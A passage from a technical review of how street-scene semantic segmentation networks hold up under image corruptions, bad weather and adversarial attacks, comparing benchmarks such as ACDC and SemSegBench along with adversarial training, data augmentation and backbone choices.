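| ICNet | 65.9 | 45.8 | 8.4 | 29.7 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 6.3 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 59.8 | 11.0 | 32.4 | 51.8 | 34.4 | 8.4 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 30.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 12.0 |
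| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 64.1 | 14.9 | 50.2 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 18.8 |

Noise and snow reduced accuracy far more than blur or low contrast. Realistic noise was less harmful than standard Gaussian noise, and realistic lens blur lowered PSPNet's mIoU by only 1.9 points. Robustness also depended on the network. PSPNet and DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 scored almost the same on clean images, but their scores in fog differed by 30 points.

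High clean mIoU did not guarantee robustness. GSCNN had the highest clean mIoU, 80.9%, but scored only 2.6% under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

Synthetic fog only imitates real fog. *ACDC* (2021) introduced a dataset of 4,006 real driving images, divided equally between fog, night, rain and snow, with matching images of the same places in normal conditions. It uses the same classes as Cityscapes, so researchers can train a network on Cityscapes and test it on ACDC.

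Night is still the hardest condition. In *LiDSeg* (2026), even networks trained on ACDC reached only 54.9–56.0% mIoU at night. Fog, rain and snow may be easier to correct together because they mainly scatter and weaken light similarly across all three colour channels.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* compared the synthetic and real tests using networks trained on Cityscapes. Average mIoU over 15 synthetic corruptions had a very strong positive correlation with scores on ACDC. The correlation was strong for synthetic snow alone, but weak for synthetic fog and brightness. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) studies the same question in more detail.

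This correlation might not hold for adversarially trained networks. Seven of the 15 synthetic corruptions are noise or blur, while ACDC includes fog and night scenes. If adversarial training improved performance under noise but worsened it in fog, as it does in classifiers, it could raise the synthetic average and lower the ACDC score.

### Do robustness to attacks and to corruptions go together?

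SemSegBench tested 76 trained segmentation models on three datasets. It attacked each model with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, using 20 steps, and recorded the lowest mIoU. It then applied the 15 corruptions at the middle severity level and again recorded the lowest mIoU.

Almost every model failed completely under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255, so there was no variation in attacked mIoU to compare with the corruption scores. Models that did better under an ℓ2 attack also tended to do better on corruptions, but the relation was not strong. The team concluded that work on one problem will not necessarily solve the other.

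The ℓ2 comparison also involves much smaller perturbations. The attack took 20 steps of 0.1. If each step had that ℓ2 length, the total perturbation was at most 2, compared with about 79 for FGSM at 8/255 on a full-size Cityscapes image. The weak relation therefore applies to very mild attacks and may not hold for the usual ones.

In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues tested 14 segmentation models on Cityscapes images, damaging only part of each image. Transformers withstood natural corruptions better than convolutional networks but were much more vulnerable to attacks. The researchers suggest that the transformers' attention layers let a local attack spread.

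Researchers attacked the same region several times, each time targeting pixels that the network still labelled correctly. This estimates the worst case better than one attack does, though an attacker could not necessarily cause all the errors with a single perturbation. Combining the outputs of a transformer and a convolutional network gave a better balance between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural corruptions, but the vehicle would have to run both networks.

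These comparisons show that architecture can affect the two kinds of robustness differently, but not how adding adversarial training to the same architecture would affect them.

### The missing test

No published study appears to report mIoU on clean, attacked and corrupted images for the same adversarially trained street-scene network, let alone compare single-step with multi-step training on all three. SemSegBench includes tests with both attacks and corruptions, but its results for adversarially trained networks cover only clean and attacked images.

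Related work uses other defences. In *PEARL*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined rain removal with protection against attacks in a step before segmentation. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* added depth estimation as a training task to defend against both noise and attacks.

Existing figures allow a rough prediction for networks trained only on attacked images. Halmosi and colleagues trained a PSPNet on PGD attacks at 8/255, and it scored 32.74% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images. A network rarely does better on damaged images than on clean ones, and Kamann and Rother's ordinary PSPNet scored more than 32.74% on 11 of the 19 corruptions. On those 11, this kind of adversarial training would almost certainly make the network worse.

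The two teams used different set-ups, and Kamann and Rother's ordinary PSPNet scored higher on clean images than Halmosi and colleagues' normally trained one. Scaling up the 32.74% to allow for this gives about 39%, and Kamann and Rother's network scored above that on nine corruptions. Adversarial training could still help with Gaussian noise, snow and frost, where their network scored 8–16%. The prediction does not apply to half-adversarial networks, whose scores on clean images fall much less.

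A direct test would take little computation. Testing a network on 500 images with 19 corruptions at five severity levels would take 47,500 forward passes, whereas SEA needs 450,000 gradient steps for the same images. The public DDC-AT PSPNet could be tested without any training.

Comparing single-step and multi-step training would require new networks trained each way, with the same radius and the same share of adversarial examples. The comparison should test a radius of 1/255 as well as 8/255, because the Cityscapes studies of adversarial training have used about 8/255, and that radius slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images in Kireev and colleagues' experiment.

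### Data augmentation

Data augmentation changes the training images without using the network's gradients, so it usually takes much less computation than an attack. *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020) is an early example for street scenes. Its augmentation encourages the network to rely more on shapes than on textures, building on the finding that image classifiers that do this withstand common corruptions better.

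Augmentation can also target particular weather conditions. *Cityscape-Adverse* (2024) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add conditions such as night and snow to Cityscapes images. Training on the edited images raised DeepLabv3+'s average mIoU on ACDC from 42.6% to 48.9%. Convolutional networks gained 6.4 points on average and transformers gained 4.3. DDRNet gained 23.5 points at night when trained on both the original and the edited images.

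The quality of the edited images matters. When the same DeepLabv3+ was trained on a different synthetic dataset, its mIoU on ACDC fell to 30.3%, 12.3 points lower than without any synthetic data. Generating the images also takes computation, although a developer can reuse them for every later network.

General-purpose augmentation is simpler to apply than adversarial training. In Yin and colleagues' classification tests, AutoAugment, a set of image changes chosen to raise accuracy on clean images, improved robustness to nearly all corruptions and did better overall than adversarial training. *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) compared AutoAugment with a method that chooses augmentations according to what the network handles badly. When the networks were trained only on Cityscapes, that method did better on ACDC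 in fog, rain and snow, but AutoAugment did better at night.

Some augmentation may also help against attacks. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) reports that training on images repainted in other visual styles improved robustness to both corruptions and attacks. Convolutional networks became nearly as robust to corruptions as transformers. But this training does not search for the worst perturbation, so the gain against attacks needs testing with an attack ensemble like SEA before anyone treats the method as a substitute for adversarial training.

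Another option is to add small correction modules to an existing network. *Instant Video Models* (2025) did this for a DeepLabv3+ network on VIPER, a set of driving scenes from a video game.

| Damage | mIoU without modules (%) | mIoU with modules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 5.1 | 39.9 |
| JPEG compression | 10.9 | 33.7 |
| Missing image patches | 6.0 | 40.5 |
| Missing frames | 36.9 | 40.6 |
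| Elastic distortion | 37.7 | 40.3 |

The modules helped most when the corruption greatly changed the image's appearance. They also made the masks steadier from frame to frame, which matters for planning. But the team trained the modules specifically for these corruptions, so the results do not show how well they would handle unforeseen ones.

### Larger pretrained backbones

A developer can also replace the backbone. In SemSegBench, networks with transformer backbones performed significantly better on corrupted images than those with convolutional ones. The number of parameters was only weakly related to robustness.

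*Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (2026) found that careful training, including artificially damaged images and balanced sampling of scenes, carried over to new images more reliably than larger and more complex models did. The paper's entry to a bad-weather segmentation competition reached 59.9% mIoU on the test images.

Large-scale pretraining does not always help either. In *U-SEG* (2026), networks built on DINOv2, a family of transformer backbones pretrained on a huge image collection, scored lower than an ordinary ResNet-50 on Cityscapes, even after longer training and several attempts to adjust the method. DINOv2 had previously done very well in the BRAVO challenge, a competition on reliable segmentation of driving scenes. In *U-SEG*'s tests on the more varied ADE20K, a small DINOv2 model easily beat the ResNet-50. *U-SEG* attributes the Cityscapes result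 to the dataset's lack of variety, which would also limit what a developer can gain by fine-tuning a large backbone on Cityscapes alone.

Labelled images of the actual conditions may help more than a larger network. In ACDC's tests, most methods for adapting a network from normal to adverse conditions without new labels did no better than the unadapted network. A network trained on just 100 labelled images of adverse conditions beat even FDA, one of the adaptation methods.
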